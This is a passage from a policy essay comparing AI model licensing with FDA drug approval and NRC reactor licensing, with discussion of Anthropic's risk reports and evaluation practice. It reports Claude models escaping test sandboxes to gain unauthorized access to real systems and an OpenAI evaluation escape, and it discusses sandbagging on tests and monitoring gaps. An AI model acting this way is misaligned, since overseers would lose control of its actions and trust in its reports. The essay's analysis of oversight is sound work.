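Mythos Preview was also the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3 of its policy, adopted in February. Under earlier versions, Anthropic mainly asked whether a model had crossed a threshold and so needed the next Safety Level. It still has to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it now puts more weight on an overall risk assessment that considers the model's abilities, its behavior and the safeguards together.

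The thresholds also changed. The AI research threshold used to refer to an entry-level researcher. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by fitting two years of progress into one. A separate threshold covers opportunities for sabotage, and Anthropic accepts that Mythos Preview and some earlier models have crossed it.

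When tests are saturated, a yes-or-no threshold pushes a company to claim more certainty than it has. Under the new policy, Anthropic could report that the risk from automated research remained low and that it was less confident of this than for any prior model. But outsiders no longer have a fixed threshold to cite when they object that a model hasn't passed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on a later report, Zvi expects developers to change a threshold whenever a model that seems harmless crosses it, and to act on an obvious danger even if the model is technically below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions look good so far, but he would still like them to honor a threshold when it seems wrong in a particular case, because that is the purpose of a commitment.

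Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to partners that maintain important software, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic's scaling policy didn't require this restriction, and the research threshold had little to do with it. The decision was based on a danger that testers had found, so it depended much less on Anthropic's difficult judgments about what the model couldn't do.

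### Errors that came to light later

While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think they posed significant safety risks at that level of capability, but it wrote that the same standard of rigor would not be enough for more capable models. In June it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as very low.

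On July 30, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reported three cases of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of past tests in which it believed a model could have had internet access. The search missed some transcripts, and in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company found a fourth incident among those it had missed. That incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so Anthropic hadn't known about it when it released Opus 4.6 in February.

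Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" in its second Risk Report, published in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) connects the increase to the year's incidents. Part of Anthropic's argument is that monitoring would probably catch a seriously misaligned model. Zvi replies that the company had failed to notice its models' internet access until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

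The August argument also still includes a claim about what the models can't do. According to Zvi, its first premise is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The evidence for this premise comes largely from tests, and a model that acts covertly could deliberately underperform on them.

The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident than before. It explained, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in its models' capabilities. This assessment concerned a model that Anthropic was using internally and had no plans to release.

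The Risk Report also revealed a problem with safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months in 133 million exchanges with contractors. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, adds that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and retroactively downgraded its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had based the February rating on the assumption that the filters were on. A regulator that approves a model because of its safeguards therefore also needs evidence that they are running for every group with access.

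### OpenAI's requirement for safety cases

In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios. As with Anthropic's decision over Opus 4, the lack of a convincing pass was enough to change the company's plans.

In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases. It now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review addresses Barnett and Thiergart's worry about harm before release.

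A safety case would also have to give the reasons that Stein-Perlman found missing in 2025, such as why a high score on a biology test is compatible with safety. Outsiders can check those reasons only if OpenAI shows them the case. METR found the flaws in Anthropic's survey because Anthropic had privately shared the questions with it. The published results alone wouldn't have revealed how the questions were worded.

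## How drug approval treats conditions that were not tested

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, regularly makes the kind of decision an AI licensing authority would face. A company tests a new drug on a limited number of people, and the FDA decides whether it can be sold to everyone who might need it. The FDA approves drugs even though many future patients will be older or sicker than the people in the trials, or will take the drug for longer or alongside other medicines. Anyone who holds that finite tests can never justify granting a license has to reject drug approval too, or explain what makes AI different.

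### What the law requires

A drug's maker has to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. FDA's draft guidance for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), gives the legal definition. It requires adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts can conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug will have its claimed effect under the conditions of use on its label. Experts can responsibly reach that conclusion without being certain. The standard covers only the labeled uses, just as a safety case covers only a stated use.

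FDA used to expect two such trials by default, although since 1997 the law has also let it accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as results from related drugs. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), Prasad and Makary, then senior FDA officials, announced that one trial would become the default. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former officials had concerns about how FDA developed and announced the policy. The June 2026 draft guidance puts the policy into practice. FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial, according to *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

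Under the draft, how strong the evidence for a drug must be depends partly on how likely the drug seemed, before the trial, to work. Companies usually design a trial so that an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. Suppose only 10% of drugs of a certain type work, and a trial detects 90% of those. Out of 1,000 such drugs, 90 effective ones and about 22 ineffective ones would succeed, so a fifth of the successes would be false. Requiring success in a second independent trial as well would cut that share to less than 1%.

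The FDA considers two trials with different designs potentially more persuasive than two identical ones, because an unrecognized flaw is less likely to affect both. The same reasoning applies to the three AI evaluations that all left out the hospital receptionist.

Passing a capability evaluation is more like evidence that a drug is safe than evidence that it works. A trial shows that a drug works by finding an effect, such as lower blood pressure, but a model passes when testers don't find the capability they tested for. FDA assumes that all drugs have adverse effects, so it doesn't require proof that a drug is harmless. It asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks under the conditions on the label. A riskier drug may need a larger or more certain benefit. For a fatal disease with no good treatment, FDA will accept more uncertainty about whether the drug works, because rejecting or delaying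 an effective drug also harms patients.

### How many people are enough

For drugs that people take long-term for conditions that aren't life-threatening, FDA uses a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) recommends that about 1,500 people take the drug, some only briefly. Of these, 300 to 600 should take it for six months and 100 for at least a year.

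Treating 300 to 600 people for six months is usually enough to see whether the more common side effects become more or less frequent over time, and to catch delayed ones that affect roughly 0.5% to 5% of patients. If none of the 100 people treated for a year has a serious side effect, the company can be reasonably sure, by the rule of three, that the true one-year rate is no higher than 3%.

Trials with 1,500 people are not expected to characterize side effects that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000. There is an 86% chance that the trials will include no case at all. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will have liver failure. The FDA grants the license knowing that it may have missed such a harm.

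The regulators and companies based these numbers on past experience of when side effects appear, the chance of detecting side effects of a given frequency, and what was practical. They did not derive them from an acceptable level of risk. They describe the choice of 100 people for a year as largely a judgment. They thought most side effects first appear within a few months, but admitted that the information about this was incomplete.

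If animal studies or related drugs suggest a harm that develops late, the company needs a larger or longer study. It may also need one if the benefit is small or only a few of the people treated will benefit, as with a preventive drug for healthy people. A smaller study can be enough when few people have the disease. When the guideline came out, Japan accepted as few as 500 people in total because it required surveillance after approval.

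### A negative result that regulators accept

Regulators have worked out in detail what a reassuring result requires for one rare harm, torsade de pointes, an abnormal heart rhythm that can cause sudden death. Some drugs for unrelated conditions can lead to it by lengthening the QT interval, the time the heart's main pumping chambers take to activate and recover electrically in each beat, as recorded by an electrocardiogram (ECG). Companies have had to withdraw several drugs after documented cases.

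Drug trials very rarely record a case of torsade, even with drugs known to cause it. FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), another ICH guideline, therefore says that the absence of cases in trials is not a sufficient reason to dismiss the risk when ECGs or other data suggest it. So far, this agrees with the trigger-only view.

Under the guideline, researchers instead run a "thorough QT study", which measures the QT interval because it changes far more often than torsade occurs. Like the hacking puzzles, the interval is a stand-in, and it is an imperfect one. Drugs that lengthen it by about 5 milliseconds or less don't appear to cause torsade, but the FDA acknowledges that they might raise the risk by an amount too small to detect.

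The researchers usually give the drug to healthy volunteers and compare it with a placebo. The people who read the ECGs don't know who took which. At each time point, the researchers calculate how much longer the average interval is on the drug than on the placebo, and take the largest difference. The study is negative if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for this difference is below 10 milliseconds. A negative result gives reasonable assurance that the true average effect is no more than about 5 milliseconds.

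Suppose two studies each measure a difference of 3 milliseconds. The first is large and careful, so its upper bound is 6 and the result is negative. The second is so noisy that its upper bound is 12, which makes the result positive. A company therefore can't get a reassuring result by running a study with too few people. But in the AI studies that start by assuming no uplift, a small study makes a pass more likely.

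But a study can be precise and still wrong. If the ECG readings consistently miss small changes, the study will produce a small estimated effect with a narrow confidence interval for any drug. To rule this out, researchers give some volunteers a positive control, usually a drug already known to lengthen the QT interval by about 5 milliseconds.

FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) sets three conditions for the control. The study must detect a statistically significant lengthening of the QTc interval in the people who took the control. This effect should be close to 5 milliseconds, because a study that detects a much larger effect might still miss one of 5. It should also be similar to the control's usual effect, since a smaller one suggests that the study underestimates effects. If the study meets these conditions and finds no 5-millisecond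 effect from the new drug, FDA treats the finding as evidence that the drug doesn't have one. The trigger-only view denies that a negative result can be used in this way.

Researchers also test doses well above the normal one, if they can do so safely, because some patients will have unusually high levels of the drug in their blood. They may, for example, have kidney disease or take another medicine that slows the drug's removal. Companies can now omit the positive control if they have tested a high enough blood level, commonly twice that of the most affected patients. This is presumably because even a slightly insensitive study would detect a problem at such a high dose.

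If researchers can test the highest drug level expected in patients but can't safely exceed it, laboratory and animal studies that show a low risk can make up for the lack of testing above it. Without such studies or a positive control, FDA states a "reluctance to conclude a lack of an effect", but says that a true average effect as large as 20 milliseconds is still unlikely if the upper bound on the estimated effect is below 10. Such a study can therefore still support a weaker claim.

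After a negative QT study, routine ECG checks are almost always enough in later trials, whereas a positive study leads to closer monitoring. A negative study also removes one obstacle to approval, since FDA can delay or refuse approval if a company hasn't adequately assessed the risk, but it doesn't get a drug approved by itself. If later patients develop torsade or a markedly longer QT interval, the company has to investigate again despite the negative result.

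### What a positive control for AI would be

Kaur proposes using a reference model that has the dangerous capability as a positive control for AI. The QT study suggests how to choose and use such a model.

Suppose that in an earlier trial an older model raised novices roughly to the level of people with some security training, which is the threshold in the hospital example. When the puzzle test works properly, this older model solves about 16 of the 50 puzzles. The testers run both models with the same tools and token budget, and the graders don't know which model produced which results. If the older model solves about 16 again, the new model's score of 9 is evidence that it is less capable than the older one. If the older model solves only 8, something is wrong with the test, perhaps a broken tool or too small a token budget, and the new model's score is weak evidence of what it can do.

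A much more capable model would be a worse control. It might solve 45 puzzles even with a broken tool, so its success wouldn't show that the test can detect a model that is only just dangerous.

Another control would check how well the testers can elicit a model's skills. A regulator could give them a password-locked model like those in *The Elicitation Game*, without telling them the password or which skill it unlocks. If they couldn't elicit that skill, a low score they reported for a new model would be weaker evidence that the new model lacked it.

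The equivalent of a high dose would be a test under conditions more favorable to an attack than any likely attacker could arrange, such as double the token budget with refusals removed. This works less well for AI than for drugs. Researchers can measure the concentration of a drug in the blood, model how the QT interval changes with it, and predict the effect of untested doses, although FDA considers predictions within the tested range more reliable than those above it. An AI model's performance also depends on its tools, prompts and further training, so doubling the token budget might not have shown how much GPT-4 Turbo would improve with new scaffolding.

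A positive control also can't rule out sandbagging by a new model, since the older model could do as well as expected while the new one held back. Drug researchers don't have this problem, because a drug affects the heart the same way whether or not it is part of a trial.

### Approval with a tighter limit to follow

FDA once approved diabetes drugs with only a loose upper limit on their cardiovascular harm, provided that the company established a tighter limit afterwards. *Cardiovascular Safety of New Drugs for Diabetes* (Krentz and Hompesch) attributes this policy mainly to rosiglitazone, a widely prescribed diabetes drug that came under scrutiny after an analysis suggested that it raised the risk of heart attacks. FDA accepted lower blood sugar as evidence that a diabetes drug worked, but lower blood sugar didn't show how the drug affected the heart.

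Under FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), companies had to compare the rates of serious cardiovascular events, including heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease, in people taking the new drug and in a control group. The risk ratio is the rate in the drug group divided by the rate in the control group. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.8 means the rate was 80% higher with the drug. The next step depended on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for this ratio.

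| Upper end of the interval before approval | What followed |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | The company needed another large safety trial before it applied |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | FDA could approve the drug if its benefits outweighed its risks, but generally required a later trial to show that the upper end was below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | FDA generally didn't require a later cardiovascular trial |

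A drug could therefore go on sale while the evidence was still compatible with, say, 70% more heart attacks and strokes. But FDA warned that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below the 1.8 limit.

If the groups are the same size and have equal numbers of events, a company needs about 45 events in total to bring the upper end below 1.8 and about 225 to bring it below 1.3. If the 1.3 limit had applied from the start, a company would have had to run a much larger or longer program before anyone could buy the drug.

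The FDA also changed who took part in trials by telling companies to include elderly patients and people with advanced diabetes or impaired kidneys. These patients have more heart attacks and strokes, so a trial produces evidence faster, and they are likely to use the drug once it is on sale.

In March 2020, FDA withdrew this guidance and replaced it with a new draft. None of the cardiovascular trials completed under the old policy found an increased risk of events caused by blocked blood flow, such as heart attacks, and some found a lower risk. FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) drops the fixed limits but recommends far more exposure than the ICH guideline. At least 1,500 people should take the drug for a year, instead of 100, and at least 500 for two years. The main trials should provide at least 4,000 patient-years (one patient taking the drug for one year is one patient-year). They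 should also include at least 500 people with moderate to severe kidney disease, 600 with cardiovascular disease and 600 over 65.

FDA could relax one requirement and tighten another because companies had run many trials of comparable drugs. An AI regulator would have few comparable models to learn from at first. It could still copy the two-stage design by letting a developer release a model to a limited group on fairly good evidence and requiring stronger evidence for a wider release. But FDA suggested that diabetes trials might have to last at least two years, and an AI developer would probably have replaced its model before a trial that long ended.

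### Patients outside the trials

Drug trials deliberately exclude some patients. Until researchers know how a drug affects the QT interval, FDA suggests excluding people who already have a long interval, heart failure or low potassium, or who take other drugs that lengthen the interval. This protects volunteers, but also means the first data come from the people least likely to be harmed. If the early results are good, later trials can admit a wider range of patients. When FDA reviews the safety data, it considers how the exclusions might have affected the results.

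FDA sometimes wants another trial, for example because the company plans to sell the drug to an age group that the first trial didn't include. In other cases the company can rely on the evidence it already has. Results in adults can support approval for children if the disease, the way the drug works and the response to treatment are similar enough in both groups, and the company has to back up each of these similarities. An AI developer who uses a model's results on puzzles to draw conclusions about how it would perform on real hospital networks needs the same kind of support.

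The FDA can also limit an approval through the label, which states who should take the drug, how much to take, and what to watch for. But the FDA may not accept a warning as protection if doctors and patients are unlikely to follow it. By this standard, an AI developer couldn't rely on terms of service that forbid hacking, since the users who most worry the regulator are the least likely to obey them.

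Other harms appear only after approval. Reports of torsade often don't appear until large numbers of people have taken a drug, so the FDA examines reports of sudden deaths and abnormal heart rhythms once the drug is on sale. The agency can then change the warnings, require further studies or take the drug off the market.

These later checks are less dependable than they appear. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had made 85 commitments to run further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 and submitted 8 for review. A regulator that approves a product partly because more evidence will follow needs a way to ensure that the further studies are done.

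### When the mechanism replaces numbers

Some therapies are for so few patients that a large trial is impossible. In February 2026, the FDA published a draft of *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*, which covers treatments tailored to individual patients with a specific genetic disease. The draft followed a late 2025 article by Prasad and Makary.

According to Arnold & Porter, the article proposed combining several kinds of evidence. Scientists should understand the biology of the disease well, and the therapy should act on the underlying defect. Researchers should confirm that it did, for example by showing that a gene edit succeeded. They should also know how the disease progresses without treatment, so they can tell whether the therapy helped the patient. McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* (2026), another law firm's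 summary, stresses that this is not a new approval pathway and that the therapies must still meet existing legal standards.

The framework is mainly for showing that a therapy works when few people can take part in a trial. FDA also uses mechanisms to argue that a harm is absent, which is closer to an inability argument. Drugs that lengthen the QT interval usually do so by blocking a heart-cell channel called hERG. Monoclonal antibodies, which are large proteins, are unlikely to affect this channel, so FDA doesn't require a thorough QT study for them unless something else suggests a risk.

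A developer could make a similar argument for a model that only transcribes speech, because nothing in its training would teach it to attack a network. The argument doesn't work for a general-purpose model trained on much of the internet, including a great deal about computer security. The developer would instead have to look inside the model and show that it lacks the skill. Carpenter and Ezell discuss research on models' inner workings as a possible complement to behavioral tests, but in 2024 they considered it an open question whether this research could reveal much about how large models behave.

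### Where the comparison with AI fails

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective AI licensing on the FDA model may not exist yet, though they don't consider such licensing impossible. The FDA's powers took decades to develop. Under a 1906 law, the government could inspect drugs and remove them from the market but couldn't block new ones before they were sold. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became a requirement in 1962. The statistics and clinical trial methods that regulators now use also developed over this period.

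Drug regulators mostly know which harms to look for. Researchers have measured liver damage from medicines for decades, and they know how often it leads to a transplant or death. AI testers have no comparable list of harms, and they tend to test for dangers that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

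Drug trials can study people who resemble future patients, and patients want the drug to be safe. But the people who matter most in a misuse evaluation are rare and are trying to cause harm. If 1 user in 100,000 wants to break into a hospital network, a random sample of 1,500 users has a 98.5% chance of including none of them. Testers therefore have to imitate the attackers instead. The result then depends on the testers' skill and inventiveness, which confidence intervals don't measure.

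A drug also stays the same after approval, so reports from thousands of patients are all about one product. AI developers update their models, and customers fine-tune them or connect them to new tools. Each change can alter the risk and make earlier data less relevant. These changes also make it harder to decide whom to license. Carpenter and Ezell cite *Safe before sale* (2023), a report by Stein and Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, to support the idea that regulators might want to approve what deployers do with a model as well as what its developer does. But deployers often lack the expertise and access to test a model properly.

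The FDA usually knows when a company runs a trial, because the company has to register the drug with the agency before testing it on people, and because hospitals and outside scientists take part. An AI developer can test a model privately and choose which results to show. A model exactly at the hospital threshold passes about 45% of the time, so if its developer tried three different sets of 50 puzzles, the model would have about an 83% chance of passing at least once. A regulator that saw only the best result would be misled, so it would need to know about every test.

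The most serious difference is that harm from an AI model can spread. Most drugs can harm only the people who take them, and a rare side effect produces cases one at a time. In the earlier example, doctors might recognize the pattern after a few dozen cases of liver failure, and withdrawing the drug would protect everyone who hadn't yet been harmed. A single attack with an AI model could disable the networks of many hospitals at once, before anyone had reported a problem. Drug regulators also deal with some risks that spread, such as infections from biological products, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that specialists in infectious disease know at least some of the warning signs.

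This also changes how to weigh benefits against risks. A patient who takes a new diabetes drug accepts some risk in return for better control of their own blood sugar. Patients in a hospital that loses its computers may never have used the model, and they have no say in whether its benefits to other people justify the risk to them.

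## How the nuclear design basis treats conditions that were not tested

The FDA approves a drug only after people have taken it, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, approves plants that have never been through the accidents that matter most. A company can't break the largest cooling pipe of a finished reactor to see whether the emergency pumps keep the fuel from melting, because the fuel would melt if the pumps failed.

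A company applying to license a nuclear plant has to show that the plant would withstand its design basis, a set of conditions and postulated accidents that ranges from ordinary operation to pipe breaks and earthquakes. It shows much of this by calculation. This is an encouraging precedent for licensing AI models for use in untested conditions, because nuclear engineers have an explicit method for using test results to predict how a plant would behave in conditions they haven't tested.

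### From a broken pipe to a temperature limit

In the light-water reactors that US power companies run, water carries heat away from thin fuel rods, each made of uranium pellets inside a metal tube called the cladding. If a large pipe breaks, the water rushes out, which engineers call a loss-of-coolant accident. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which can melt if nothing cools it. Every plant therefore has an emergency core cooling system to pump in more water.

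The federal regulation 10 CFR 50.46, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, governs these systems. The company first postulates pipe breaks of different sizes and in different places, up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe with water pouring from both ends. It must include enough breaks to give assurance that it has calculated the effects of the worst ones.

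A computer model then predicts how each accident would unfold. The company compares the model's predictions with experiments, estimates their possible error, and shows a "high level of probability" that the plant would stay within fixed limits. The calculated temperature of the cladding may not exceed 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, about 1,200 degrees Celsius. Oxidation may not use up more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. The calculated amount of hydrogen produced when hot cladding reacts with water or steam may not exceed 1% of what all the cladding around the fuel could produce.

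The rule also requires the core to keep a shape that water can still cool, and cooling to continue for as long as the remaining radioactivity makes it necessary. *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution* (2026) traces the temperature and oxidation limits to this concern about shape. The limits stand in for a coolable shape, much as the 15 puzzles stand in for the ability to help a novice break into a hospital network.

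The company's duties continue after the NRC accepts the model. If someone finds an error that changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 degrees, the company must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for redoing the analysis or taking other action. If the corrected result breaks a limit, the company must propose immediate steps to bring the plant back into compliance. An AI regulator could copy this rule fairly easily. If a developer's testers found that a new scaffold raised the hospital model's score from 9 to 13, the developer would have to report it, even though 13 is still a pass.

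### Two ways to allow for error

At first, companies could do the calculation only by following Appendix K to the NRC's licensing rules. According to an NRC staff paper on decay heat, Appendix K contains about 40 required or acceptable features, many of them deliberately pessimistic.

Under the current text of eCFR's *ECCS Evaluation Models*, engineers normally assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power when the pipe broke. They also multiply a standard estimate of the heat from decaying fission products by 1.2. Together these assumptions add about 22% to that heat. Engineers also assume that the most damaging single failure has disabled part of the emergency cooling system. For some breaks, they must treat all the emergency water injected during an early phase of the accident as lost.

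In 1988 the NRC added a second method, citing the considerable research done since the original rule (NRC, 1988). A company may now use a best-estimate model, which describes the accident as realistically as possible, if it allows for the model's uncertainty. NRC's *Statistical Methods for ECCS Analysis* shows that the staff had already told the commissioners in 1983 that they would let companies use statistics to justify relaxing some of the pessimistic assumptions.

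Suppose a best-estimate model predicts a peak of 1,700 degrees, and engineers find that errors in the model and its inputs could plausibly add 300. They would report 2,000, which is within the limit. Using Appendix K, they might calculate 2,150 for the same plant. The Appendix K figure is less informative about what would happen, but engineers can calculate it without knowing exactly how wrong each part of the model is.

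With the best-estimate method, engineers could also apply the statistics of clean trials to simulated pipe breaks instead of real ones. They could draw the uncertain inputs at random and run the model 59 times. If every run stayed below 2,200 degrees, they could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such runs would. But this conclusion is only about runs of the model, and no number of extra runs can show whether the model is right.

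Engineers need less knowledge to make pessimistic assumptions, but they must know which conditions are worse. More heat and less water are obviously worse. Where it isn't obvious, Appendix K sometimes requires them to calculate both cases. For example, they must assume that the coolant pumps have locked if that gives hotter cladding, and otherwise that the pumps spin freely.

Testers of the hospital model can likewise assume a larger token budget and no refusals, but they can't specify a worst-case scaffold because the worst one may not exist yet.

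### The Semiscale tests

The early history of this method is less reassuring than the rule. In the 1960s companies ordered reactors of up to 1,100 megawatts, although operating experience was limited to reactors of about 200 megawatts or less. A short NRC history calls the practice "design by extrapolation". By 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, had issued 38 construction permits for reactors larger than Oyster Creek, a 515-megawatt plant which began operating only that year.

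AEC staff knew this was a weakness. In 1967 Edson Case, who directed the AEC's reactor standards, accepted that one could extrapolate from the existing plants to the larger ones, but asked how much confidence anyone could place in the result. A longer history on the NRC's website describes how the AEC learned how much confidence was justified.

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four "semiscale" tests of emergency cooling. They heated a simulated core electrically, let the water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

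The rig was a poor copy of a reactor. Its core was 9 inches long instead of 144, and it had one cooling loop where commercial plants had two to four, which made it easier for water to bypass the core. The result showed that engineers' methods for predicting these accidents had missed something important, but given these differences, it didn't show that real systems would fail.

Other tests around the same time raised similar doubts. Reactor manufacturers maintained that cladding would hold up to 2,700 degrees, but researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or after 35 minutes at 1,950. Stephen Hanauer, who led the AEC's review, then learned that the semiscale rig had already been dismantled and that there was no money to rebuild it, and asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

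The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, until the *Washington Post* reported them in May 1971. In June the AEC issued interim rules before its own review was finished. The rules limited the cladding to 2,300 degrees and required manufacturers to assume that emergency water would bypass the core in the first phase of the accident, so that a quarter to a third of it would be lost. Some plants would have to reduce power, by an estimated 7% or 8% at two reactors in Florida.

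This part of the history fits the trigger-only view, because a bad result from an unrepresentative rig was enough to tighten the rules, though a good one would have been a weak reason to relax them. The AEC's own licensing board went further. In December 1971, it announced that it lacked the information to grant an operating license to the Indian Point II plant in New York. No test had shown that the plant was dangerous, but the board couldn't tell from the evidence that it was safe and considered that sufficient reason to withhold approval.

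Public hearings on the cooling rules ran from January 1972 to July 1973, with long breaks. The NRC historian Wellock (2021) writes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that opponents accused the AEC of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position. The permanent rule followed in January 1974 and lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees. Its Appendix K still contains an assumption that emergency water bypasses the core.

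### What the LOFT reactor showed

The AEC had been planning a better experiment since the early 1960s. The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), also in Idaho, was a working reactor that researchers could put through loss-of-coolant accidents. It produced 50 megawatts of heat, perhaps a sixtieth of what a large commercial plant produces. Its designers scaled its parts so that the whole system would respond like a full-size plant.

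Poor management, a change of plan and budget cuts delayed it for years. Its 44 experiments ran for nine years, ending in July 1985. By the time they began, regulators had already issued the 1974 rule and licensed many large plants.

*Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) reports that the cladding stayed well below the licensing limit even as the test conditions moved closer to those that licensing calculations assume. In June 1982 researchers simulated a complete break of a main pipe and a loss of outside power, and delayed the emergency water accordingly. The cladding reached about 1,480 degrees. Only a small part of the emergency water bypassed the core, so the problem from the semiscale tests was much less serious in a more realistic system.

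The predictions were also wrong in an unexpected way. In most of the large-break tests, water cooled the cladding sharply during the first phase of the accident, before the emergency system had taken effect. The computer models of the time couldn't calculate this accurately. The temperature sensors attached to the rods could act as small cooling fins, so researchers first had to rule out that the sensors had caused the cooling. Experiments at other facilities showed that the effect was real.

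They also found that it would not appear if the coolant pumps lost power at the moment of the break and had no flywheels to keep them turning. Modro and colleagues expected similar conditions to prevent it in commercial plants. In 1989, newer models predicted the water flow relatively well but still didn't match the cladding temperatures during this phase.

So a validated model can still be wrong, but engineers have measured some of its errors and know their direction. Linebarger, who summarized the first nuclear tests, concluded that the early cooling would probably occur in a large commercial reactor too, and that licensing calculations were therefore more conservative than people had thought. LOFT was part of the research that preceded the NRC's 1988 rule change, which allowed less pessimistic calculations. Good test results did help to justify an approval here, though this required a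 rig much closer to a commercial reactor and about a decade of work.

NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria* explains that the NRC later proposed new limits because researchers had discovered ways for cladding to become brittle that the original limits didn't cover. Companies now want to leave fuel in reactors for longer, and a central concern in the 2026 review of the criteria is that this fuel could break up and scatter in an accident. The old experiments are stronger evidence about the old fuel than about fuel used in this new way.

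### New designs and aging equipment

The NRC requires more for a reactor that differs significantly from the light-water designs licensed before 1997 or that relies on new ways to stay safe. eCFR's *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications* gives the company two options for meeting this requirement, 10 CFR 50.43(e).

An applicant can demonstrate each safety feature through analysis, tests, experience or some combination, and show that the features work together acceptably. It also needs enough data, across normal operation and specified accidents, to assess the tools it used for the analysis. Alternatively, it can test a prototype plant over the same range of conditions. A prototype is similar to the planned design in size and in all its features, which largely avoids the scaling problem in the semiscale tests. The NRC can require extra safety features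 or a different site for the prototype in case something goes wrong during the tests.

The requirement for data on the analytical tools would be the hardest for an AI developer to meet. Developers can produce plenty of scores, but a regulator would also want evidence that the method used to predict a model's behavior in real use from those scores is reliable.

A prototype test would examine the full-size model, which makes this route look easier, but the test conditions may not match those the model would face after wider release. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, it could learn how the model behaved when they used it, but those partners would not try to attack a hospital. Testers would have to play attackers to produce the accident sequences. The escape from OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation also shows why a regulator might want the NRC's power to require extra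 protection during the tests.

Smaller parts of a nuclear plant can be tested in conditions close to the real ones. A sensor or a pump motor may have to work in hot steam and high radiation after decades in service. Under 10 CFR 50.49, *Environmental qualification of electric equipment important to safety for nuclear power plants* (eCFR), companies establish the temperature and pressure the equipment would face in the most severe design-basis accident in which it has to work. If they qualify the equipment by testing, they first age it, naturally or artificially, to its expected condition at the end of its installed life.

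If that isn't practicable, they can age it less and replace it sooner. They also add margins for "unquantified uncertainty", such as differences between manufactured units, normally on top of any conservative assumptions already used to calculate the conditions.

If the aging rule applied to the hospital model, testers would evaluate it with the tools and techniques that users could plausibly have on 31 March, when its license ends, rather than those they had on 1 January. If the testers couldn't predict how much these would improve in three months, the regulator could grant a one-month license. I think this is the most useful thing that AI licensing could borrow from nuclear practice, because a regulator that was unsure about the future could shorten the license without having to resolve the doubt first.

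### Accidents outside the design basis

The design basis protects people only against accidents that somebody thought of and judged credible. Nuclear engineers have long known this, and their main response is defense in depth, building several independent protections so that the public is safe even if one fails. For years the last of these protections was the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor.

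In 1966, experts reviewing two large plants realized that a melted core might have enough energy to break through the containment. Wellock quotes the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who saw that the industry could no longer call a catastrophe impossible and would have to argue that it was very improbable.

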